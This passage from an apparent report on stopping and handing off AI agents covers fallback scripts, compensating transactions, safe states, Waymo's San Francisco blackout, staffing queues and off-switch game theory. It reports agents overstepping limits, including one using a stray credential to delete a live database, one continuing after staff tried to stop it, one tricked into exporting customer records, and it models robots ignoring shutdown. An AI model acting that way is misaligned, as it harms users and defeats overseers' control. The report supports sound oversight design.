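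This works because amounts of money can be added up and the bank tracks the total. A recoverable region can't be defined as precisely for an agent that sends email, because one message may do no harm and the next may disclose the payroll. The practical equivalent for such actions is to hold each one before it runs, using the consent pause or the reviewing model.

The simple controller must also be independent of whatever went wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other physical AI systems, warns that backup components may share software, communication links or power supplies with the components they are meant to replace. A script that reads account numbers from a file the agent can edit has the same weakness, even if the script has no bugs.

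Simplex can return control to the complex controller once the system is well inside the recoverable region. That makes sense if a gust of wind caused the trouble, but less sense if a planted instruction in an invoice did, because the invoice will still be in the mailbox when the agent resumes. Under the 2023 text of Regulation 157, the driver can't reactivate the system after a minimum risk manoeuvre until the car has restarted. I would be wary of automatically returning control to an agent with access to a bank account, and a person should decide when to do so.

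### Fixed procedures for software agents

The mildest fixed procedure is to hold the agent's queued actions. If the alarm was false, nothing is lost, because the harness can release the queue later. But the procedure should check each action again before releasing it, as after any long wait for approval. It also can hold only the actions that are still in a queue the company controls.

A further step is to return the agent to read-only access. It can still help work out what happened, while the script or a person makes any changes.

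Restoring a snapshot replaces the current data with a copy saved earlier. It works well for files and databases, but it also erases any good work people have done since the copy was made, and it has no effect outside the copied system. If the company restores its accounts to nine o'clock, all the invoices the agent has paid since then will appear unpaid, and a script that relies on the accounts will pay them again. The script has to compare the restored accounts with the bank's records before it pays anyone.

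If an action has already taken effect elsewhere, the company may be able to run a compensating transaction, which is a new action that offsets the old one. A refund offsets a payment, for example, though both stay on the record. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described a systematic version in 1987, which they named the saga. Each step *T*ᵢ of a long task has a matching compensation *C*ᵢ. If the task fails after step *k*, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

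*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₖ, *C*ₖ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

An agent might pay an invoice by reserving the money in the budget, marking the invoice as "being paid" and then instructing the bank. If the agent fails before the last step, the script compensates by removing the mark and releasing the reserved money. Once the bank has sent the money, no compensation is certain to work, because a refund needs the supplier's cooperation. The script should then mark the invoice as paid. Designers should therefore put the step that is hardest to undo as late as possible. Compensations can also fail partway through, so they need to be safe to repeat.

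Finally, a scripted workflow can continue the routine part of the task. It does the most to limit the harm an interruption causes, but it also takes new actions, so it needs the most testing.

### The payment run under a script

Suppose the company cancels the agent's credential at three o'clock, and the script takes over with its own credential. The script first retrieves from the bank a list of every payment the bank has accepted that day. Of the 24 payments the agent completed, 18 have reached the suppliers' banks, and six are waiting for the four o'clock transfer.

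| Invoices | Can the company stop the money? | What the script does |
|---|---|---|
| 14 not yet submitted | Yes, by holding them | Pays those that match a purchase order and an account on file, and holds the rest |
| The timber invoice | Yes, it is already on hold | Leaves it for someone to phone the supplier |
| Payment 26, with an unknown result | Perhaps | Looks it up by its reference and never retries it without an answer |
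| 6 waiting at the bank | Yes, until four o'clock | Cancels any that don't match the company's records |
| 18 already sent | No | Checks them and reports any that look wrong |

The script shouldn't cancel all six waiting payments just because it can. Cancelling them could cost £300, at the earlier figure of £50 for each genuine invoice left unpaid. If 11 of the 14 unsubmitted invoices match the company's records, paying those 11 cuts the cost of delay from £700 to £150.

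For the 18 payments already sent, the remedy depends on the mistake. If the agent paid a regular supplier twice, the script can draft a request for a refund or a credit against the next invoice. If the money went to a thief, the script can only report it to the bank and to a person at the company. It should do so quickly, because the bank may still be able to freeze the money.

### When stopping causes harm

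A safe state is a condition in which a system can be left without further harm until someone attends to it. For cars, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. But *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that a robot can cause harm by stopping suddenly while balancing or bearing a load, and concludes that no single response is safe for every task.

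A half-completed data migration raises the same problem in software. Suppose an agent starts moving an online shop's customer records to a new database at two o'clock, when the shop closes for the night. The move takes three hours, and the shop reopens at six. If the agent stops at half past three, half the customers are in each database. This is harmless until six, when the shop can't open properly with either one.

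The procedure can either undo the work or finish it. If undoing the work takes as long as doing it, the procedure can undo it only until four o'clock, when two hours of moving would take two hours to reverse. After that, a script could still copy the remaining records and finish by about five. However, if the agent has been damaging records as it copies them, finishing the job spreads the damage, and the least bad choice after four may be to keep the shop closed. The choice of procedure therefore has to depend on why the agent stopped as well as how far it got.

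A better design creates safe states along the way. The agent could move customers in batches of 500, with a register the shop could use to look up which database holds each customer's batch. The script would only have to finish or undo one batch before stopping, and the shop could open with the move half done. This design takes more work to build and has to be in place before the agent starts.

Even a good safe state is safe only for a limited time. Held invoices, for example, are safe until late fees begin. Safe states also differ in how much danger remains. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, which contains proposed guidance for the UN's new rules on self-driving cars, would accept stopping in the lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. These outcomes leave the car in very different amounts of danger, since a car on a hard shoulder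 is safer than one in a live lane. A procedure that is safe for one car can also cause trouble when many cars follow it at once, as in the San Francisco blackout.

The rules may also leave regulators with little evidence on how often a stop is itself dangerous. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an engineering standards body's comment on the draft, noted that manufacturers wouldn't have to report a car that stopped in an unsafe place, and that the draft didn't define an unsafe place. Companies that use agents could easily make the same omission if they record that the script ran but not what state it left behind.

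A procedure also needs clear conditions for entering and leaving the safe state. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires a self-parking car to go straight to its stopped state if it recognises misuse or damage, but not if a brief location error makes it seem to have left the permitted area. The car may leave the stopped state when a person drives it manually. Similarly, an invoice script could ignore one dropped connection to the bank, and end only when a named person takes over the remaining invoices.

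### The stop requirement in the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. The people who oversee such a system must, as appropriate and proportionate, be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it halt in a safe state.

This requirement doesn't apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but according to the National Law Review, an amendment postponing it took effect on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants could fall within these categories, but one that only pays invoices probably would not.

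Article 14 doesn't define a safe state. It also gives a person the means to stop the system, whereas the UN's car regulations require the car to stop itself when the person doesn't respond. A company could therefore install a stop button and still have no plan for when nobody is there to press it.

The Act lets the provider build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to put in place. For agents, the deployer will probably have to do much of this work. A provider can build a button that ends the agent's process, but only the shop knows when it reopens, and only the invoice company knows which payments its bank can still cancel.

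## How handoffs fail

A handoff fails when a person or monitor recognises the need to intervene, but effective control doesn't reach a capable recipient in time. Someone who presses a stop button doesn't have effective control if the agent carries on, and a clerk without a bank login isn't capable of finishing a payment run.

A handoff can also fail because nobody notices the problem. In their study of failed agents, Wang and colleagues describe an agent from the app-building service Lovable that wrote a login check backwards, so it blocked authorized users and let in unauthorized ones. More than 170 apps went live with the fault, and nobody tried to take control because nobody knew that anything was wrong. By contrast, staff at an Australian telecommunications firm knew that a bot was sending out technicians by mistake, but it kept sending them after the staff tried to stop it. Better testing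 might have helped Lovable's users, but the telecommunications staff needed a stop control that worked.

### The study of 695 incidents

Wang and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, began with 3,754 records from two public collections of AI incidents. They searched for records that named any of 98 agent products, that the collections had tagged as involving agents, or that had "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each one against the news reports behind it and excluded 255 in which the system wasn't a deployed agent, caused no actual failure or harm, or failed in a way that didn't involve the people around it.

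Two of the researchers then sorted a random 200 incidents into kinds of failure and revised the definitions more than sixteen times. To test the result, they independently coded 139 incidents and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. Three of the twelve kinds concern people's ability to stop or repair harm:

| Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Total | Kappa |
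|---|---|---|---|---|
| An attempted stop or handoff did not restore human control | 25 | 17 | 42 | 0.91 |
| The problem was visible, but there was no time to stop the action | 6 | 54 | 60 | 0.91 |
| Nobody could undo or correct the result | 22 | 20 | 42 | 0.79 |

An incident can count under more than one kind, so the totals can't be added together.

Of the 42 failed stops and handoffs, 25 were low-autonomy cases. Most of these involved chatbots that carried on after a user objected, such as Replika companions that continued making sexual advances. Those users wanted the chatbot to behave differently and weren't trying to take over a task. The other 17 were high-autonomy cases, which are closer to the subject of this report and include the OpenClaw agent that kept deleting email.

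Of the 60 incidents with no time to intervene, 54 involved high autonomy. These were 22% of the high-autonomy incidents, compared with about 1% of the low-autonomy ones. A higher share makes sense, since an agent that works alone for many steps can finish a harmful step before anyone looks. But Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from the sizes of the counts. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so the comparison partly reflects newer products.

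Even a successful handoff may achieve little if nobody can undo what the agent has already done. Google's Antigravity agent, for example, deleted an entire drive partition while clearing one project's cache. The command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed.

None of these counts measures how often failures occur in use. The 42 failed stops and handoffs make up 6% of the incidents, but we can't calculate the share of all handoffs that fail because the collections don't record how many handoffs people attempted. The researchers also excluded every case without a failure or harm. If ten handoffs failed and one made the news, the study would contain that one case whether people had attempted a thousand handoffs or a million.

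Press coverage probably favors severe outcomes, consumer products and English-language stories, and the search also missed some cases. The researchers checked 280 of the records they had set aside and found that 23 belonged in the study, which suggests that the study missed more than 200 cases overall. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of categories is probably more reliable than the counts.

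### The nine-second deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds, according to PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane.

The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. While doing a routine task in a test environment, it found a credential on the user's machine for Railway, the company that hosted the database. PocketOS had obtained this credential to manage web domains, but the credential gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anyone who deleted a database through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent its request directly to Railway's API, which deleted the data immediately,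 with no undo option.

No handoff could have worked in that time, which makes this the extreme form of a handoff that comes too late. Drivers often take over in less than nine seconds, but they are already at the controls. Someone at PocketOS would have had to notice the request, understand it and cancel the credential. Nobody recognised the need to intervene until the data was gone, so Wang and colleagues classify it as a case with no time to intervene rather than a failed handoff.

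Railway's remedy was to delay permanent deletion. According to its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), data deleted through the programming interface is now also recoverable for 48 hours, which gives people time to step in without having to react faster. The same remedy wouldn't work for a disclosure. In another of the 695 incidents, someone tricked a financial firm's agent into exporting 45,000 customer records, and the firm's system logged the export only after the data had left.

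### Missing facts, missing people and unclear control

The PocketOS case also shows how a person can take over without the facts they need. The agent's request made the backups look unavailable on Railway's website, but Railway keeps separate offsite copies for disasters and later recovered all the data. A customer who relied on the website would have concluded that the backups were lost, and might have started rebuilding the records by hand.

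Sometimes nobody suitable is available to take control. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has a hotline for emergency services. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an afternoon in June 2025 when the city's emergency dispatchers called the hotline five times and spent 38 minutes on the calls without getting an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text.

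According to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), California has since passed a law requiring companies that run driverless cars to have a phone line by July 2026 on which emergency workers can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. That should help, but a deputy chief of the San Francisco Fire Department told the city's supervisors that remote staff are sometimes unable to move the cars.

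People at the scene may also be unsure who is in control. When a driverless car gets in the way of a crew fighting a fire, the firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they try to speak to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't reposition the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can move it. At each stage, the crew has to find out whether the car, the remote staff or a firefighter should act next.

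The opposite confusion occurs when a person has taken control and the automation doesn't respond. Hogan reports in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that Waymo issued a recall in November 2026, partly because its cars had trouble at intersections where police or city workers direct traffic by hand. On a freeway, one of its cars tried to pass a police car that was weaving across the lanes to hold traffic back. The officer was in charge of the road, but the car kept driving as though the ordinary rules applied.

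### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. The sequence below combines times from Smart Cities Dive, SFMTA and Waymo's filing to the state regulator (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12:00 | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
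| 1:09 | A significant outage begins, according to the power company |
| 2:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking the way |
| About 3:00 | The outage peaks, and Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 | Requests from the cars to remote staff rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 | An ambulance sets out, and a stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
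| 5:43 | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew, and ten minutes later they are still on hold |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which the car couldn't proceed without outside help. KQED and the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, confused stops with cars when they wrote of more than 1,500 stalled cars. After over 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its own staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that emergency workers moved two others, but the city's records show emergency workers moving cars in at least four incidents.

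Some of the stops, such as waits behind other stationary vehicles, had nothing to do with dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop happened at a different crossing, the cars would have made about 5,400 crossings without a long stop, so they could handle most dark signals.

The stalled cars still caused serious trouble. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on for 53 minutes. Stalled cars blocked public transport in at least seven incidents and held up one vehicle for 41 minutes. Passengers couldn't get through either. Transport Topics (2025) reports that one man waited about three minutes for customer support, then got out of his stationary taxi and walked.

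SFMTA found 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six the previous Saturday. It cautions that the city's records can't fully distinguish the effects of the cars from those of the blackout. Emergency calls were about 40% above average, and most had nothing to do with driverless cars. But 42 is probably an undercount, because city staff had more urgent work than reporting these incidents.

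### A consent pause without enough people

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from remote staff that it can go, and waits for the answer. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the remote worker sends advice but doesn't take control of the car, which then typically proceeds. The confirmation is therefore a consent pause rather than a handoff.

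The pause failed because too few people were available to answer, and because waiting wasn't safe. Unlike a held payment, a car that waits at an intersection blocks it. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car that reaches a safe state while it waits for advice counts as Level 4 automation, meaning it doesn't need a person as its fallback. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, he says, it is arguably only Level 3.

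The failed pause then caused handoffs to fail. Dispatchers wanted Waymo to take charge of particular cars and move them, but the surge in requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, Waymo told the city's supervisors. Emergency workers ended up moving some of the cars themselves.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began to have trouble, but it waited nearly an hour after the requests surged. The cars were still on the streets after the suspension, which may be why the city received so many reports over the next two hours.

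Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. When a fleet is small, each car can send more requests before the people answering them fall behind.

### How many people the requests occupy

Suppose *N* vehicles each send *r* requests an hour, and each answer takes *s* seconds. The average number of people the requests keep busy is:

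*a* = *N* · *r* · *s* / 3,600

If 500 vehicles each send one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, *a* is about 4.2, so the requests occupy about four people. If a blackout raises the rate to twelve requests an hour per vehicle, they occupy fifty.

These figures are illustrative, but KQED gives some real ones. In March 2026, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles. If each vehicle sent one request an hour and each answer took 30 seconds, the fleet would need 25 operators. If the 829 cars in the blackout area had each sent twelve requests an hour while the rest kept sending one, the fleet would have needed about 101 operators, more than Waymo had.

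### Why queues grow before everyone is busy

Fifty people would not be enough for work that occupies fifty people on average, because requests don't arrive evenly. When several come at once, some have to wait, and staff can't make up for this with the time they spent idle a few minutes earlier. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang studied this problem for telephone exchanges in the early twentieth century. With *n* people on duty, and a probability *P* that all of them are busy when a request arrives:

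average wait = *P* · *s* / (*n* − *a*)

As the spare capacity, *n* − *a*, shrinks towards zero, the wait grows without limit. The table applies the formula to 500 vehicles and ten staff. It assumes that requests arrive independently and that answer times vary randomly around an average of 30 seconds.

| Requests per vehicle per hour | Share of staff time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 42% | Less than 0.1 s |
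| 1.80 | 75% | 4 s |
| 2.16 | 90% | 20 s |
| 2.28 | 95% | 50 s |
| 2.38 | 99% | Nearly 5 min |

When staff are busy 90% of the time and vehicles wait only 20 seconds on average, a 10% increase in requests raises the average wait to nearly five minutes.

Once requests arrive faster than the staff can answer them, the formula no longer applies, and the queue grows until most of the fleet is in it. At twelve requests an hour, a vehicle drives for five minutes between requests. Ten people can answer 20 requests a minute, which keeps only 100 vehicles moving. The other 400 stand still, and each waits almost 20 minutes for a 30-second answer. If the rate jumped suddenly, about 350 vehicles would be stationary within ten minutes, leaving little time to call in more staff.

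Real delays could be longer still. Smith noticed in pictures of the blackout that some of Waymo's cars were blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system treats each car's request as independent, because the person answering may not learn that the car in front has to move first. Smith also speculated that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than a staff shortage alone would have.

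### Requests with a shared cause

If 500 vehicles each send an average of one request an hour for unrelated reasons, such as a badly parked van or a confusing sign, the hourly total stays close to 500. It falls between 478 and 522 in about two thirds of hours, and would practically never reach 1,000 by chance. A company can therefore plan for the average plus a small margin.

A blackout gives hundreds of vehicles the same reason to request help at the same time, but it barely changes the average request rate. If the rate jumps from one request an hour to twelve for five hours a year, the yearly average rises only from 1 to 1.006 requests an hour. A company that based its staffing on that average would see no reason to hire more people.

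The same cause can also weaken the help that people expect to fall back on. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's own facilities lost power, passengers overwhelmed its customer support, and the fire department received 58% more calls than usual. Smith points out that the cars couldn't have received any advice if the blackout had also cut wireless communications, which an earthquake could do.

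Software agents can produce the same surge. Suppose a bank merger gives hundreds of suppliers new account numbers on the same day. The invoice agent, which normally asks the clerk to check a changed account on one invoice in forty, now asks about all forty. If each check takes a ten-minute phone call, the clerk's work rises from ten minutes to nearly seven hours. Other companies' clerks are phoning the same suppliers, so the calls take longer.

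### What Waymo changed

Waymo can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more information about the dark signals, so they send fewer requests to remote staff. One decision about a region replaces hundreds of nearly identical decisions about single intersections, which probably helps more than any affordable increase in staff. It also removes some human checks. How much this reduces safety depends on how often remote staff used to tell a car to wait, which Waymo's accounts of the outage don't include.

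A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now also triggers an internal alert, so Waymo can respond sooner, for example by suspending service. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents, trained hotline staff and created a system for prioritizing urgent problems. They couldn't say how many extra staff they had hired, and they declined to commit to connecting the cars' software to the city's "avoid the area" messages, which tell companies to keep their cars away from emergencies.

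Regulators have asked for plans more than for proof that they work. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that commission staff asked Waymo in May how it would protect riders during major disruptions. Waymo described its procedures, and the staff approved its expansion in August. San Diego's transit agency had cited the blackout in objecting that the cars could block its buses and trolleys. The staff ruled this objection outside the scope of their review because another state agency oversees whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

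The changes also mainly address one shared cause. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 several Waymo cars caused traffic jams during a storm because they couldn't get through flooded streets, and the company again suspended service in the city.

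## Choosing between a pause and a handoff

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars asked for confirmation when too few people were free to answer, although the same arrangement had worked in smaller outages. So the right intervention depends on the people available and the state of the task, as well as on the agent. There is an argument for asking the user and another for taking away the agent's authority, and a company can check the premises of both.

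### The argument for asking the user

An agent in doubt should ask its user if four things are true:

1. The user knows something that the agent doesn't.
2. The user will examine the request.
3. The user has time to answer.
4. The user can refuse without making matters worse.

Users nearly always know better than the agent what they want, such as whether a folder of old notes matters, but they may know no more than the agent about the outside world. A clerk can't tell from the timber invoice alone whether the supplier has changed banks, so asking the clerk helps only if the clerk phones the supplier or checks another record.

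People vary widely in how carefully they examine requests. Anthropic's testers refused 14% of dangerous commands, while volunteers using Hossain and colleagues' Consent Ledger refused 76% of unsafe requests.

A user may be unavailable because it is night or because several agents are waiting for them. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for a missing detail, continue with work that doesn't depend on it, or ask. The agent may ask sooner when it has more independent work, presumably because it can keep working while it waits. Asking sooner puts more demand on the user. In the model, the agent can also withdraw a question, which would spare the user from answering one that no longer matters.

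Refusing makes matters worse when the proposed action, such as switching a server back on, would prevent harm, or when it would complete something dangerous to leave unfinished.

The argument also assumes, as Horvitz's rule does, that the agent can tell when it is in doubt. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as loan approvals. Even when given an estimate of a prediction's likely accuracy, the models used very different thresholds. One usually acted rather than asked once the estimate passed about 53%, while two others still usually asked when they were almost certain to be right. Without the estimate, models overrated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. One model made almost perfect choices after it was trained to weigh the expected harm of a mistake against the burden of asking, but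 only when it received the estimate. These models predate the current generation, so the exact figures have probably changed. Still, a rule in the harness, such as "ask about any account that isn't on file", is a safer trigger than the agent's own sense of doubt.

### The argument for removing authority

Taking authority away makes sense under different conditions:

1. The agent's judgement is itself in doubt.
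2. Whoever takes over will do better.
3. The transfer is safe.

A doubtful action isn't enough reason to doubt the agent's judgement. The changed account number on the timber invoice gives the clerk reason to question only that payment, but if the clerk refuses it and the agent tries to make it through another tool, the clerk has reason to question everything the agent does next.

A single mistake is harder to interpret, because it might be isolated or the first of several. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, tested whether recent errors help to predict later ones. In simplified form, their model of the error rate at time *t* is:

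*λ*(*t*) = *μ* + Σᵢ *φ*(*t* − *t*ᵢ)

Here *μ* is the ordinary rate of errors. Each earlier error, at time *t*ᵢ, adds an amount *φ* that fades over time. Yan and colleagues fitted such models to logs of coding agents and to 950 runs of a benchmark. In both, the error history improved predictions on held-out data. In one session, an agent looked for a script in the wrong place, although an earlier search had found it, and later reported that some setup was missing from a file it had already read.

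The coding logs held back for the test contained only 52 errors, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory. Hard tasks could also produce several errors in a row without one causing the next. But in either case, a supervisor has reason to watch the agent more closely.

The person who takes over may do no better than the agent if they lack the facts, are out of practice, or have been approving every request for hours. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that people make decisions involving ambiguity, authorization or the choice of a recovery plan when there is time to think, and that automatic protection handle fast physical hazards.

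A transfer is unsafe if nobody knows which actions have taken effect, if the agent and its replacement can both act, or if the task can't stop where it is. These problems are reasons to prepare the transfer better or delay it briefly, but they don't make the agent's judgement any more reliable.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an agent gains by deferring to a person. In their game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to the person, where *U* may be positive or negative. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a rough idea. The robot wants whatever is best for the person and has three options:

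- It can act immediately, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the action and wait while the person allows it or switches the robot off.

If the person always decides correctly, waiting yields *U* when the action is good and 0 when it is bad. The gain from waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is:

Δ = E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

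E is the average over everything the robot considers possible. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. An uncertain robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, because being switched off would mean the action was bad.

For example, an action might have a 60% chance of gaining £100 and a 40% chance of losing £100. Acting immediately yields £20 on average, while waiting for a person who always decides correctly yields £60. If the person is wrong with probability *e*, waiting yields 60 − 100*e*, which is better than acting only if *e* is below 40%. When the possible gain and loss are equal, waiting helps only if the person is wrong less often than the agent would be, so an agent that is right 99% of the time gains nothing by waiting for a person who is wrong 2% of the time.

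Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because the car has little doubt about its task and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving. For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², they show that:

Δ = *σ*² · E[*π*′] − |*μ*| · Pr(*C*)

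*π* is the probability that the person allows the action, and *π*′ is how much *π* rises as the action gets better. Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the person's judgement, and the second is the loss from the person overruling the robot at random.

If confirmation fatigue leads the clerk to approve every consent request, *π*′ in this formula is zero. When the robot expects the action to be good, the clerk never overrules it, so Δ is zero and asking achieves nothing. When the robot expects the action to be bad, the clerk always overrules it, so Δ is −|*μ*| and asking is worse than stopping.

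An overconfident robot is hard to correct, but a designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an underconfident robot is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

The result also requires the robot's reasoning to be sound. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a robot with a programming error that gives it the wrong goal in 5% of cases. In those cases it ignores advice to shut down, which leads to a loss of 50 points. The average loss across all cases is 2.5 points, and the most that anyone can gain in the game is 2, so the robot is harmful on average whatever the person does.

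The off-switch game thus supports having a sound agent ask when it is unsure about an action, but it gives much less support to relying on the agent to defer when its judgement is in doubt. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a later model, the person can't override the agent once it chooses to act, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to ask. A harness that holds every payment does so whether or not the agent asks.

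### When each side knows something different

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an agent has code that will delete files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the agent knows whether the code suits the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth 0.

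| Operating system | Running old-style code | Running new-style code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks and the person sees only "Run the code?", the person should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which earns 1 point on average. The pair do better if the agent asks only about new-style code and runs old-style code without asking, since the worst result there is −1. This earns 1.75 points on average, so it can be better for the agent to skip asking even when the person is perfectly rational.

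However, a better prompt removes the reason to bypass the person. If the prompt includes the kind of code, the person can allow only the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that, in general, the person can make every decision without loss if the agent can pass on everything it has observed. They also show that a partial improvement can backfire, because a limited message sometimes makes it best for the agent to defer less often. Their model assigns no penalty to asking, which makes deferring look better than it is in practice.

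### Asking someone who may not answer

In both games, the person answers straight away. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, studied the case where the person might not answer. Their group at the University of Southern California built software assistants, each called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and found speakers. Ten people used them around the clock for seven months in 2000.

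An early version of Friday learned from examples when to decide for itself and when to ask its user. It waited indefinitely for an answer, so colleagues sat in a meeting room without knowing whether the user would come. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision. One user's Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the user didn't answer in time. Another user's Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

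Scerri and colleagues replaced the single time limit with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that ends when somebody makes the decision. They write *H* for giving the decision to a human, *A* for letting the agent decide, and *D* for an action that buys time, such as postponing the meeting. Under *H*(5)*A*, the agent asks, waits five minutes, and then decides. Under *HDA*, it asks, buys time if there is no answer, and decides only if there is still no answer. A strategy can also pass the decision to another person.

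If the agent waits until time *T* and then decides for itself, the expected value is:

∫₀ᵀ *P*(*t*) · (*Q*ₕ − *W*(*t*)) d*t* + *S*(*T*) · (*Q*ₐ − *W*(*T*))

*P*(*t*) describes how likely an answer is at time *t*, and *S*(*T*) is the probability that none has come by time *T*. *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the values of the human's and the agent's decisions, and *W* is the loss from the delay so far. The agent should take the decision back when the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of having the human decide.

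Friday's users took about five minutes to answer at their desks and about an hour on a handheld device. Suppose waiting costs £1 a minute and the human's decision is worth £40 more than the agent's. The agent should wait if the user is at their desk, because waiting costs about £5 on average, but should decide for itself if the user has only the handheld device, because waiting then costs about £60. If the chance of an answer stays the same from minute to minute, this calculation doesn't change however long the agent has already waited. In practice, a long silence suggests that the person has gone home, so there is reason to try someone else.

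Extra time helps most when an answer is neither almost certain nor very unlikely. Scerri and colleagues also prove that no fixed number of postponements is best for every task. Their final system limited each meeting to three postponements and let users forbid particular decisions, such as any made without consulting them in the last five minutes before a meeting. It monitored nearly 700 meetings and usually made at least half of the postponements on its own. The system worked well enough for daily use, but its developers were among its users, and the figures don't show how many of its decisions were wrong.

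For an agent with a bank account, the most useful part of this work is the action that gains time for a decision. The agent can hold a payment and tell the supplier that it will be a day late. If it must eventually decide alone, it can decide not to pay. Moving control from the human (*H*) to the agent (*A*) is dangerous only if the agent then takes an action that nobody can reverse.

### A comparison with illustrative figures

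Consider an action with a 2% chance of causing a £10,000 loss. If nobody intervenes, the expected loss is £200. Asking a reviewer has an expected net benefit of:

0.02 · *c* · 10,000 − *a* − 0.98 · *f* · *R*

*c* is the share of bad actions that the reviewer catches, *a* is the cost of the question, *f* is the share of good actions that the reviewer refuses, and *R* is the cost of refusing a good action. The assumed values in the table are £2 for *a* and £100 for *R*. For reviewers who catch 14% of bad actions, *f* is 3%, the rate at which Claude Code users reject permission requests. For reviewers who catch 76%, *f* is 14%, as with the Consent Ledger.

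In this example, a handoff costs a one-off £100 for the recipient to read the records, plus £5 for each action. The recipient stops 95% of the bad actions and none of the good ones. All the figures except the reviewers' rates are invented for illustration.

| Response | Loss avoided, one action | Cost, one action | Net benefit, one action | Net benefit, ten such actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a reviewer who catches 14% | £28 | £5 | £23 | £231 |
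| Ask a reviewer who catches 76% | £152 | £16 | £136 | £1,363 |
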